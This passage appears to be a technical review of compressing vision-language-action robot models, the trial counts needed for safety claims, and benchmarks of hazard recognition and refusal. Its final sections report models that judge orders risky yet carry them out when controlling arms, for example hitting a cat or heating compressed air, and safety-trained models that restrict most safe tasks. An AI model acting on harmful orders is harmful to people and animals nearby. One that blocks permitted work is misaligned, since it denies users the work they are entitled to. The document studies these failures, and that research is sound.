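| Language | 93.3% | 91.0% |
| Vision | 80.8% | 62.4% |
| Action | 93.2% | 26.2% |

Half the language blocks could be removed without any loss, and keeping only two of the 18 nearly matched the full model. OpenVLA-OFT even improved, from 95.0% to 98.3%, when half its language blocks were removed. Removing vision blocks did serious damage from the start. The action part of π0.5 still worked with half its blocks removed but collapsed with only two left. The vision part tolerated quantization best in the QVLA study, so a part that tolerates quantization well may still be the wrong place to remove layers.

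The two-block version of π0.5 still contains about a quarter of the parameters of each removed block. These parameters produce the keys and values that the action part of the model uses from every language layer.

The full model may also have been undertrained. Zheng and colleagues, whose study of the same model is discussed below, used batches eight times as large for the same number of steps, and their full π0.5 reached 96.8%. Catching up with an undertrained model is weaker evidence of a smaller model's ability than catching up with a fully trained one.

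For the later tests, Sun, Feng and colleagues chose the blocks more carefully. Each block adds something to the data passing through the network. Imagine multiplying that contribution by a factor α, where 1 leaves the block as it is and 0 removes it. The block's score is:

importance = average of |change in the action error per unit change in α|, measured at α = 1

This method removes the blocks with the lowest scores first. With two blocks left, it reached 92.2% on LIBERO, while choosing blocks by the size of their parameters gave 81.9%.

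Retraining after pruning is essential. Without it, removing four of OpenVLA-OFT's 32 language blocks reduced success on the Goal suite from 98% to 78%, and removing eight reduced it to 18%. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) also found that pruning severely reduces both success and safety. It proposes a repair that restores some of what was pruned without any training, but the repaired model uses somewhat more memory and runs somewhat slower.

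On LIBERO-Plus, the full π0.5 model scored 81.4%. The version with half its language blocks scored 77.6%, and the two-block version scored 68.8%, which is 12.6 points below the full model.

The suites in that average differed widely. The two-block model lost only 4.2 points on the Spatial suite but 27.6 on the Goal suite. With reworded orders, its success fell from 62.9% to 30.7% on the Goal suite but only from 83.6% to 79.4% on the Object suite. This is good evidence that the missing blocks had handled language processing that most of LIBERO doesn't require. They must have had other functions too, because the two-block model also lost 40 points on the Goal suite with sensor noise.

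### Making every layer narrower

Zheng and colleagues, in the SPAR study, kept all the language layers of π0.5 but made them narrower. They reduced two widths. The hidden width is the number of values that pass from one layer to the next, and the intermediate width is the larger number that each layer uses internally. During training, a mask between 0 and 1 multiplies each of these values:

mask = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−τw))

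Training adjusts w for each value, and τ rises from 1 to 10, which pushes the masks towards 0 or 1. A penalty steers the number of surviving values towards a target:

penalty = λ × ((sum of masks − target) ÷ target)²

After 6,000 steps, the program deletes every value whose mask is below one half. The smaller model then trains for another 24,000 steps on LIBERO demonstrations. Finally, it trains in the simulator by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The language backbone is frozen during this stage, so the training can improve how the action part uses what remains of the backbone but can't restore anything the backbone has lost.

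Cutting the intermediate width barely lowered the success rate. With a tenth of that width left, the language part shrank to 0.82 billion parameters, and the success rate before reinforcement learning fell only from 96.80% to 96.45%. Cutting the hidden width did more harm. With a tenth of both widths left, the language part had 0.09 billion parameters, 96% fewer than the original, and the success rate fell to 84.55%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 93.45%, compared with 97.70% for the full model after the same training.

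A milder version kept 90% of the hidden width and 10% of the intermediate width, which left 0.74 billion parameters in the language part. After reinforcement learning, it scored 97.80% on LIBERO. If each score comes from the usual 2,000 runs, that is two more successes than the full model. On LIBERO-Plus, however, it scored 78.20%, compared with 84.45% for the full model and 56.81% for the smallest.

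The table breaks down the results of both studies by kind of change. The scores from Zheng and colleagues are those after reinforcement learning.

| Success (%) | Full π0.5, Drop-Then-Recovery | Two language blocks | Full π0.5, SPAR | Language part of 0.74 billion | Language part of 0.09 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 91.7 | 92.2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 93.5 |
| Camera | 85.4 | 72.7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
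| Starting pose | 60.3 | 36.1 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 34.8 |
| Wording | 70.9 | 61.0 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 37.5 |
| Lighting | 91.5 | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.3 | 85.7 |
| Background | 92.5 | 82.8 | 96.2 | 91.8 | 58.3 |
| Sensor noise | 87.0 | 72.0 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 75.6 |
| Layout | 82.1 | 70.4 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 46.4 |
| All changes | 81.4 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 78.2 | 56.8 |

Changing the starting pose caused the largest loss in two of the three compressed models and the second largest, after changing the wording, in the smallest SPAR model. That model also lost about 40 points when either the layout or the background changed, but only three when the camera changed. Both teams also tested on real arms, but ran too few trials to establish differences of this size.

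The smallest model's weakness is clearer from its failures than from its successes. On unchanged LIBERO it failed in 6.55% of runs, 2.8 times the full model's rate of 2.30%. The ratio was also 2.8 on LIBERO-Plus, so the failures on LIBERO already showed how the two models would compare under changed conditions. This was not true of the milder model, which failed slightly less often than the full model on LIBERO but 40% more often on LIBERO-Plus.

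The two full models in the table are both π0.5, but one scores 16 points higher on the camera test and the other scores 18 points higher on starting pose. Reinforcement learning explains only a few of those points, so most of the difference probably comes from how the teams fine-tuned the model. Sun, Feng and colleagues may have trained on the varied demonstrations that come with LIBERO-Plus, which would explain their high camera score. Either way, a published robustness score doesn't reliably predict how robust the same model will be after another team fine-tunes it.

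### Why the loss appears only under change

Part of the explanation is that LIBERO hardly tests language. A model that sees the same few dozen sentences in training and testing can treat each one as a label without understanding it. The smallest SPAR model must be using the words, because its success rate falls to 37.5% when they change, but it seems to recognise little beyond the sentences it was trained on. This explains why such a small language part is enough for LIBERO, but not why a different starting pose hurts performance so much.

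Sun, Feng and colleagues suggest that the spare language capacity also helps the model cope with physical changes. This is plausible because image information passes through the same layers as the words. If fragility depends on capacity, a VLA built with a small language model from the start should be as fragile as a pruned one.

The third possibility is that the retraining is too narrow. π0.5 had learned from varied robot data before pruning. Pruning damages much of what it learned, and retraining on LIBERO restores only what the LIBERO tasks use. The SPAR results fit this account. Reinforcement learning closed about two thirds of the gap between the smallest model and the full one on LIBERO, but only a quarter on LIBERO-Plus. If this explanation is right, a small model trained on varied data at its final size should perform better under changed conditions than a pruned one.

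### Small from the start

*What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available test of these two predictions. The researchers built VLAs around Qwen2.5 language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained them all on the same robot data, and tested them on LIBERO-Plus. Enlarging the language model across this range raised the score by less than 2.4 points. Their main model, with a 3-billion-parameter language part, scored 79.8%, so the 0.5-billion version should have scored about 77% or more.

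The SPAR models of similar size did worse, even though they were pruned from a stronger original. The model with 0.58 billion parameters in its language part scored 73.1%, and the one with 0.41 billion scored 66.3%. This suggests that compression and the retraining that follows it are the main cause of the gap. However, the two teams used different base models and different robot data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Neither team ran a direct test, which would compare a pruned model with one trained from the start at the same final size, using the same data for both.

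More of the parameter budget should go to the action part than to the language part. Sun, Xia and colleagues gained 7.1 points by copying the last layers of the language model into the action part before training, instead of starting it from random numbers. With the copied layers, enlarging the action part from the smallest version to the one in the main model raised success by 9.4 points, compared with 3.1 points from a random start.

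Other studies also find that size matters little on LIBERO:

- *What Transfers from Judging Grasps?* (2026) found almost no difference between language backbones of 2 and 8 billion parameters. A 2-billion model that had first learned to judge grasps beat an 8-billion one that hadn't.
- In *CLAP* (2026), a simple VLA called VLA-0 did slightly worse on LIBERO-PRO as its backbone grew, falling from 34.5% to 32.9% and then 30.6%. The paper's explanation is that the short robot training did more damage to the general knowledge of the larger models.
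- *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 VLAs on unfamiliar tasks and recommends broader training data over relying on more parameters alone.

A model's size matters more when it has to learn a lot at once. *StarVLA-α* (2026) trained each of its models on several benchmarks and robots together. The versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all scored about 98% on LIBERO. On one of the harder benchmarks, the 2-billion version scored 52.1%, the 4-billion version 70.2% and the 8-billion version 71.5%. A robot with a few fixed jobs can probably use a smaller model than one that has to do many different jobs.

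Complete VLAs with under a billion parameters now score well on standard LIBERO. *Mind-VLA* (2026) lists SmolVLA, with 0.45 billion parameters, at 87.3%. Zheng and colleagues list a version five times as large, with 2.25 billion parameters, at 88.75%, only about a point and a half higher. Mind-VLA itself reaches 94.4% with a 345-million-parameter language backbone taken from GPT-2, a text model from 2019. Such an old language model is enough for this score, which is another sign that LIBERO requires little language ability.

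Results for small models vary widely under changed conditions. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) presents a model with under a billion parameters that scored 90.8% on the Spatial suite of LIBERO-Plus, 4.7 points more than a version of OpenVLA-OFT seven times its size. It scored above 90% for every kind of change except starting pose, where it scored 58.3%. This is impressive, but the two-block π0.5 lost only 4.2 points on the Spatial suite, so that suite may be a poor test for weaknesses in language. A result on the Goal suite would be more convincing.

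*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolVLA and π0.5 on 8,000 cases drawn from LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO. SmolVLA succeeded in 26.1% of them and π0.5 in 79.7%. The result shows that even an unpruned model with a respectable LIBERO score can fail often under changed conditions. It doesn't show that small models are fragile in general, because the two models differ in training as well as size.

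Zhang and colleagues then changed something in the middle of each task. They ran every case twice, with identical actions until the gripper came near an object. At that point in the second run, they moved the object, shifted the camera or made one of six other changes. All fourteen models did worse, by 11.0 to 25.7 points. SmolVLA lost the fewest points, but only because it had few successes to lose. The changes turned 56.1% of its successes into failures, compared with 20.8% for the most successful model. A model badly damaged by compression could look stable for the same reason.

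### Accepting a compressed model

A compressed VLA is best treated as a new system, because test results for the original don't carry over to it. A team deciding whether to accept one could proceed as follows:

1. List the conditions that will vary on the job, and set the largest acceptable loss for each before running any tests. A humanoid that clears tables will start from a different pose each time and hear orders in many wordings, so the limits for those two should be strict.

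2. Fine-tune the original on the same data, and run both models on the same tasks from the same starting states. Count the cases in which only one of them succeeds. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) did this for two pairs of models on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With changed cameras, the new model in one pair succeeded alone 71 times and the old one 9 times, which is a clear improvement. In the other pair the counts were 31 and 28, which could easily be chance. Testing only the original can also miss deliberate attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Still There, No Longer Seen*, made small alterations to images that left a vision-language model's answers correct in full operation but wrong, in about a fifth of cases, once it discarded some of its image tokens.

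3. Judge each condition separately. With a limit of five points, the milder SPAR model would pass on camera, lighting, background and layout. It would fail on starting pose (15.9 points), wording (8.2) and sensor noise (6.8), despite having the best LIBERO score of all the pruned versions of π0.5 in the two studies. A much tighter limit would require several training runs, because Sun, Xia and colleagues found that scores on LIBERO-Plus typically vary by 1.2 to 1.5 points from one run to the next.

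4. Check that the model uses the order. Give it a blank order, a nonsense order and an order for a different object in the same scene. If the arm carries out the familiar task each time, reject the model, whatever its other scores.

5. Combine changes, and introduce some of them in the middle of a task. Fei and colleagues found that two changes together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. For changes during a task, report the share of earlier successes lost as well as the loss in points.

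6. If the model fails, prune less, retrain on more varied data or try a model that was small from the start. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied demonstrations. Its success with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with changed starting poses only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so more data may not cure the weakness that pruning makes worst. The demonstrations also came from the same generator as the test tasks. A team that retrains this way should keep at least one kind of change out of the training data.

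## Counting how many trials a safety claim needs

A limit such as "no more than five points worse" or a claim that a drone fails in under 1% of its flights is useful only if a team can run enough trials to check it. The number of trials needed is easy to calculate, and it is usually far more than robotics teams run.

### Runs without a failure

If a robot fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p at which that chance drops to 5%. For large n:

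upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

So 300 flights without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is under 1%. Rates per hour work the same way. To support a claim of under one failure in 100,000 hours, a team needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years of non-stop flight for one drone or 125 days for a fleet of a hundred. A claim at that level can't rest on flight tests of the model alone.

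A claim that a drone fails in under 1% of flights needs about 300 flights with no failures, or 473 with one. Even a drone with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 flights without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true failure rate would have to be about 0.035%.

Short tests support much weaker claims. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 successes in 20 trials only put the success rate above 83.2%. A drone that fails one flight in 20 on average would complete all 20 trials more than a third of the time. Yet tests this short are normal. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of 113 papers on robot hands, found that 39 gave the number of real trials per task or condition, with a median of 15. Another 19 described tests on real robots without giving any number of trials.

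### Compressed models on real robots

For two models with success rates p₁ and p₂ in n trials each, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly:

p₁ − p₂ ± 1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n)

The number of trials per model that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size is about:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Both pruning studies of π0.5 included tests on real robot arms. In the SPAR study, Zheng and colleagues gave a two-armed robot six tasks, from standing a bottle upright to putting an object in a backpack, and ran each model 20 times per task. In Drop-Then-Recovery, Sun, Feng and colleagues had an arm pick soft parcels out of a full container. They tested each model on 60 grasps in each of two layouts and on 20 grasps under each of six changed conditions.

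| Real-robot test | Full model | Compressed model | Difference in points (95% interval) | Trials per model to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR, six tasks | 85 of 120 | 76 of 120 | 7.5 (−4 to +19) | about 610 |
| Half the language blocks removed, two layouts | 83 of 120 | 82 of 120 | 0.8 (−11 to +13) | tens of thousands |
| Two language blocks left, two layouts | 83 of 120 | 73 of 120 | 8.3 (−4 to +20) | about 510 |
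| Two blocks left, green light | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 15 (−15 to +45) | about 170 |
| Two blocks left, container removed | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20 (−10 to +50) | about 95 |

These tests don't establish whether compression hurt the robot, because every interval includes zero and the SPAR interval also includes a loss of 19 points. Before accepting a compressed model, a team has to rule out a loss larger than it can tolerate. If both models truly succeed 70% of the time, the team needs about 330 trials per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a ten-point loss, and about 1,300 per model for a five-point loss.

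The gaps under changed conditions are weaker evidence than they look, because they are the larger gaps among the six conditions. Even if the full model and the two-block model were equally good and each succeeded half the time, with 20 grasps per condition the full model would lead by 15 percentage points or more in at least one of the six conditions in about three out of four such experiments.

The SPAR robot tests also used a fairly mild version of the pruning, which kept 0.99 billion parameters in the language part and the full hidden width. They therefore give no direct evidence about the 0.09-billion-parameter version, which did very badly on LIBERO-Plus.

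### Why the simulated gaps are firmer

If each model attempted each of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks once, the 6.25-point gap between the full π0.5 and the milder SPAR model has a margin of error of about one point either way. Chance in the trials can't explain that gap or the smallest model's 28-point gap.

The number of trials behind a simulated score is worth checking. The appendix of Drop-Then-Recovery reports 20 trials per LIBERO task, or 200 per suite, which would produce scores in steps of 0.5 points. The published scores move in steps of 0.2 points, which fits 500 trials per suite. For an average near 92%, the margin of error would be 1.9 points with 200 trials per suite and 1.2 points with 500.

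These margins apply to one trained model in one simulator. Running more episodes doesn't show how much the score would change if the team retrained the model, or whether the gap would appear on a real arm.

### When trials are not independent

The formulas above assume that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions the robot will meet. Real trials often share an operator, a camera position or a warm motor. In the parcel test, every grasp rearranges the pile for the next one. For this reason, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory in which each job starts from the state the last one left, recommends counting a whole run as one trial, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs. If whole runs are counted, Drop-Then-Recovery has a sample of one for each changed condition.

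A standard correction shows how much dependence can matter:

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per run and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same run. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, 20 grasps in one run give about as much information as seven independent grasps.

Claims about new objects or places have the same problem. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that measuring a success rate on unseen objects with a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 93 different objects, however often the robot tries each one. Half of the 40 papers that reported how many objects they tested had used ten or fewer. OpenFlyV2's 300 real flights took place at ten sites, so they are much stronger evidence about those sites than about new ones.

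Randomising the order of the trials helps with drift. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025) matched each starting scene to an overlaid image, then ran every model from that scene in random order. The person running the robot didn't know which model was in control. The team ran 50 real trials per task, model and condition. When other staff rechecked about a quarter of the trials, they disagreed about success in 2.3% of them, so the scoring also adds some noise.

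### Getting more from each trial

The SPAR tasks range in difficulty from 19 successes in 20 to 4 in 20. Stratifying the comparison by task, which means comparing the models within each task and then averaging, removes that variation. This narrows the interval to about −2 to +17 points and reduces the number of trials needed to detect the gap from about 610 to 420 per model. The pruned model also did worse on five tasks and better on none, which hints at a real loss.

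Splitting the results by condition also shows where a claim is thin. If 30 of a drone's 300 clean flights were in strong glare, the data support "under 1%" overall but only "under 10%" in glare. When a team deliberately flies more often in glare, it has to weight the results back:

overall failure rate = sum of (share of real flights in a condition × failure rate in that condition)

**Two models can be compared on real robots, as in simulation, by counting the scenes in which only one of them succeeds.** *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested a low-cost robot arm on 45 layouts. An agent built on a large language model succeeded on 64% of them, and the VLA it used for grasping succeeded on 53%. Only the agent succeeded on 10 layouts, and only the VLA on 5. If the two were equally good, each of those 15 layouts would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least this uneven would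 occur 30% of the time, so the agent's 11-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The number of pairs a comparison needs depends on how often the models disagree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* assumes they disagree in 30% of pairs and calculates that a 20-point gap needs 57 pairs. On the same assumption, a gap the size of SPAR's needs about 420 pairs. If the models disagreed in only 20% of pairs, it would need about 280. To use this method, a team has to record the result of each pair, not just the totals per task.

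**Stop early, but by a rule.** Running 20 trials, finding no clear result and adding 20 more makes a false finding more likely, because the team gives chance a second try. Sequential tests allow for repeated looks. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running score that starts at 1, and after each pair of trials multiply it by:

1 + ξ × (result of model A − result of model B)

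The factor ξ lies between 0 and 1 and may depend only on earlier trials. If A is no better than B, the score is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare A better as soon as the score reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight wins in a row for A are enough.

The results can be grades for partial progress as well as success or failure. Using grades cut the number of trials by up to 50% compared with sequential tests on success alone. For safety, though, the grade has to measure something related to harm, such as the closest distance to a person, because a drone that completes 90% of its route and then hits someone would still get a high grade for progress.

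Sequential tests save the most trials when the gap between two models is large. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) found that Octo-Small, the smaller version of a VLA, beat the larger Octo-Base on three simulated tasks. Their test needed 36, 131 and 225 trials per model, instead of the 500 per model that a fixed plan would have used for each task. On a real robot arm, Octo-Base had a 68% success rate and OpenVLA 76%, but the test was still undecided after 100 trials of each model. They estimate that a gap of that size needs a budget of about 500 trials.

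### What a smaller model makes cheaper

A smaller model needs less computing per simulated episode, so the same budget covers more lighting conditions, layouts and wordings. But SPAR's pruning only halved π0.5's inference time, and the simulator's physics and image rendering take as long as before.

Real trials take about the same amount of work for a model of any size, because somebody has to reset the scene each time. The protocol in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* requires 942 real trials to compare two models on three tasks. At one minute per trial, that takes about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring.

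Simulation that takes little compute is well suited to searching for failures. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its simulated trials near the boundary between success and failure, where a small change in the scene decides the result. Its fixed test set has 20 ordinary scenarios, 15 edge cases, 10 adversarial ones and 23 with randomised conditions. A search like this can find a fault that would not appear in thousands of ordinary episodes. The share of its trials that fail can't be used as the failure rate at work, because the search picks hard scenes far more often than they occur there.

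### Combining simulated and real trials

Simulated success rates can be too high or too low, and the size of the error varies. All five systems in Hickok's study did better in simulation than on the real arm, by 9 to 31 points, although their ranking stayed the same. In a dish-stacking task in *SimFoundry* (2026), π0 and π0.5 both succeeded every time on the real robot but scored 34% and 64% in simulation. A 30-point gap between two models in simulation can thus correspond to no visible gap on the real robot. *R2S-Eval* (2026) found differences of up to 7 points between real and simulated success rates even after careful calibration.

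Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a modest number of trials run both ways:

estimate = average result in simulation + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

If a model succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated scenes, and its real success rate is 15 points below its simulated one in 60 paired scenes, its estimated real success rate is 65%. The simulator narrows the interval around this estimate only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. In the experiments, the method needed 20–25% fewer real trials when the correlation between real and simulated results was about 0.6 to 0.7, and no fewer when it was near zero.

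The condition fails in Hickok's data. Across the five systems, 67 of the 225 pairs disagreed, which gives the differences a variance of about 0.25. The variance of the real results alone was 0.23, so in this simple form the simulator would have added nothing. Badithela and colleagues got better agreement by running many slightly shifted simulations for each real trial and averaging the results.

A small model takes little compute to run, so a team can simulate it many times, but extra simulations narrow the interval only up to a point. In one test, the interval stopped shrinking within 5,000 extra simulations, although the researchers continued to 50,000. After that point, only more real trials or a better simulator would have helped. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulators with bounds that stay valid no matter when the team stops testing, but demonstrates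 the method only on synthetic examples.

### Every new version starts again

A team can retrain or requantize a small model in a day or so, but each new version needs its own 300 clean flights. It also needs its own simulator correction, because the simulator's error differed greatly between the models Hickok tested. The scenes, scoring rules and list of known failures can be reused. It makes sense to test each new version against them in simulation first and run real trials only on versions that pass.

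Picking the best of several versions also inflates the measured success rate. Suppose a team makes ten versions that all truly succeed 70% of the time, tests each one 20 times and keeps the best. On average, the chosen version will have scored 85%. The team therefore needs to run new trials of that version and count only those towards the claim.

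## Testing hazard recognition and refusal of unsafe orders

A robot can do harm by carrying out an order correctly, because some orders should not be carried out. "Close the microwave" is harmless unless a cat is in the door's path. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model, on that scene. The model answered yes when asked whether closing the door would be risky. But when it controlled a simulated arm, it closed the door and hit the cat, even though its plan was to keep clear of the animal.

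A model may fail to detect a danger, detect it and act anyway, or follow an order whose wording makes the harm obvious. These failures need separate tests because they have different remedies. For example, a better camera may help a model detect a hidden cat, but it won't stop the model from following an order to put a knife on a baby.

### Not noticing the danger

The simplest test is to describe or show a scene and ask what could go wrong. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks do this with cases based on US hospital injury records. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes making questions in the first version harder by adding a fact that reverses the right answer.

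*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of the benchmark, which contains 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images that are each paired with a limit of the robot, such as its maximum load. On the written scenarios, the three largest models tested picked the most likely injury in 92.3% of cases on average. Smaller models generally did worse, though not strictly in order of size. GPT-5-mini scored 20% lower than GPT-5, but the even smaller GPT-5-nano scored only 5% lower. The models' makers haven't published parameter counts. GPT-5 scored 40% lower on video than on text, which is worrying for a robot that relies on its cameras.

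*EMBGuard* (2026) presents two models trained to check robot plans for hazards. The one with 2 billion parameters had a hazard accuracy of 6.6%, and the one with 4 billion reached 23.4%. However, 92.1% of the cases that the larger model classified as safe were safe. Roughly classifying cases as safe or unsafe may therefore need less ability than identifying the hazard.

A moving robot also has to notice hazards in time. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) reports that models detected unsafe actions in household videos best at about five frames per second, or 200 ms per frame. The drone model Cosmos3-Edge took 0.6 seconds per step on a server card, so it would miss two of every three frames. In *HomeSafeBench* (2025), a separate benchmark, the model explores a simulated home and reports hazards, so it can also miss a hazard because it never looks in the right direction. A test of a text-only planner such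 as IronLLM should use descriptions generated by the camera software rather than tidy, handwritten ones.

### Noticing it and acting anyway

Researchers look for this failure by giving a model the same scene twice, once as a question and once as a task. Chang and colleagues did this with 91 household scenes in which completing the order always causes harm. They tested twelve vision-language models that controlled a simulated arm through simple commands, including a command to refuse.

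Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the orders risky when asked. When in control, the twelve together refused in 27.3% of episodes, caused harm in 37.4%, and failed at the task in the rest. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, called 95.6% of the orders risky but caused harm in 63.4% of episodes when in control.

In 48.7% of the harmful episodes, the model's written notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. The notes show the model recognizing a danger and going ahead in only 16.3%. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. A good score on questions about hazards is therefore weak evidence that a model will think of the danger while it carries out a task.

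*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on real hardware. The researchers gave frontier models five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text, but refused in only 18% of 612 trials in which they directed a real robot's gripper. In simulation, telling the models what the objects were made no difference. In the 174 real runs where they complied with the burner order, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability.

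The control software may be part of the cause. According to *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026), the software's only exit was for goals the robot couldn't achieve, so the models had no ready way to decline an order. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Chang and colleagues' models had a refusal command and seldom used it.

There is little evidence on how the gap between recognising hazards and acting on them changes with model size. Gemma 4 31B was the smallest model of known size that Chang and colleagues used to control the arm. It judged 93.8% of the orders risky but never refused one. It caused harm in only 16.5% of episodes because it failed at most tasks. *SafetyALFRED* (2026) reports that large open models recognised hazards in questions but struggled to deal with them during tasks, while smaller models struggled with both. A small model could therefore have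 a narrow gap simply because it also fails the questions.

Some dangerous tasks can be done safely with the right precautions, so refusing them would be a mistake. IS-Bench, another benchmark for household robots, tests whether a model takes those precautions, such as turning off the burner after cooking.

### Obeying an order that should be refused

SafeAgentBench tests whether a model acting in a simulated home obeys orders that state the harm in words. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of models by size. It has 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of two to eight images, all artificially generated. The model must choose to proceed, refuse, ask a question or take precautions. In the sequences it can also recover from a failure or call a person. A fully correct answer also names the risk and gives a workable next step.

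These are the results for the sequences:

| Model | Harmful orders accepted | Went ahead when it should have held back | Safe tasks restricted | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 78.5% | 75.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 13.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.1% | 22.1% | 22.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 7.0% | 26.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B after safety training | 0% | 0% | 71.9% | 24.6% |
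| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 0% | 0% | 71.9% | 27.4% |
| A program that always answers "take precautions" | 0% | 0% | 100% | at most 30.0% |

Without safety training, the 2-billion-parameter model accepted 62 of the 79 harmful orders and the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 11. On single images the two were almost equal, at 16.9% and 18.0%, but the smaller model did worse when it had to follow events over several images. Two models from one family don't establish a general rule. No model in this comparison had fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the acceptance rate for a model of IronLLM's size is unknown.

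VLAs are harder to test because they output only movements, so the closest they can come to refusing is staying still. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) used a strict rule that counted any movement as unsafe, and reports that ten families of robot models moved in every hazardous case. Chang and colleagues tested eight VLAs, and only OpenVLA ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes. But OpenVLA also completed none of the safe tasks, so its stillness is poor evidence of caution.

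*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each unsafe task with a safe one that needs the same movements, to distinguish robots that avoid the hazard from robots that lack the skill to complete the task. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a cooktop. The tests also record whether the arm approached the object, whether it reached a point where harm was nearly unavoidable, and whether it completed the task. A robot that drops the power bank just above the cooktop therefore does not count as safe.

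Disguising an order changes the average result only slightly. Chang and colleagues' reworded orders led to harm in 34.9% to 40.5% of episodes, compared with 37.5% for plain orders. Weaker models were easier to mislead. When the rewording hid a dangerous object, the three strongest models still refused at least 92% of the scenes they had refused when the order was plain, while GPT-6 Luna still refused 36% of its scenes and Kimi K3 17%.

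### What compression does to refusal

Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, wrote 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs and tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, an older model that answers in text. They sorted its answers to the harmful inputs into clear refusals, compliance and nonsense:

| Version | Clear refusals | Nonsense | Compliance |
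|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 0% | 61.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |
| 30% of parameters pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% of parameters pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |

Pruning half the parameters clearly damaged refusal. Measuring only compliance with unsafe orders would have shown an improvement, because the pruned model had become too incoherent to comply. The 5.1-point drop in refusal after quantization could be chance, since the margin of error on a difference is about 6.5 percentage points if the 420 cases are treated as independent. Comparing the quantized and unquantized models' answers case by case would give a firmer result.

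The pruning method removes individual parameters and doesn't include the retraining that robot developers usually do afterwards. Retraining might restore some refusals, but only if the training data contain examples of refusals.

Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce refusals. They copied the internal values of one component at a time from a run on a harmless input into a run on a harmful one, and measured how far the balance shifted between words such as "Sorry" and "Sure". The part that passes image information to the language model had the largest effect, followed by several middle layers. But the refusal rate was 32.5% after pruning the 30 most influential components and 32.6% after pruning 30 random ones. A developer therefore can't count on preserving refusals by leaving a few components unpruned.

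Compressing a language model may change how it refuses requests while its scores on standard ability tests stay stable. Elluru and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chhabra and Khalili that found this in text-only models.

### What fine-tuning does

Teaching a VLA new tasks can make it more dangerous even if the training data contains nothing harmful. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned three VLAs on demonstrations without hazards. In the hazardous scenes, π0.5's harm rate then rose from 19.0% to 34.6%, π0's from 2.0% to 13.8% and OpenVLA's from 1.1% to 11.0%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in four VLAs and confirmed it on a real robot arm. One of the four was VLA-Adapter, whose standard version has a language backbone of about 0.5 billion parameters. This is the closest evidence to a result for a model with under a billion parameters, but VLA-Adapter outputs movements and can't refuse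 in words.

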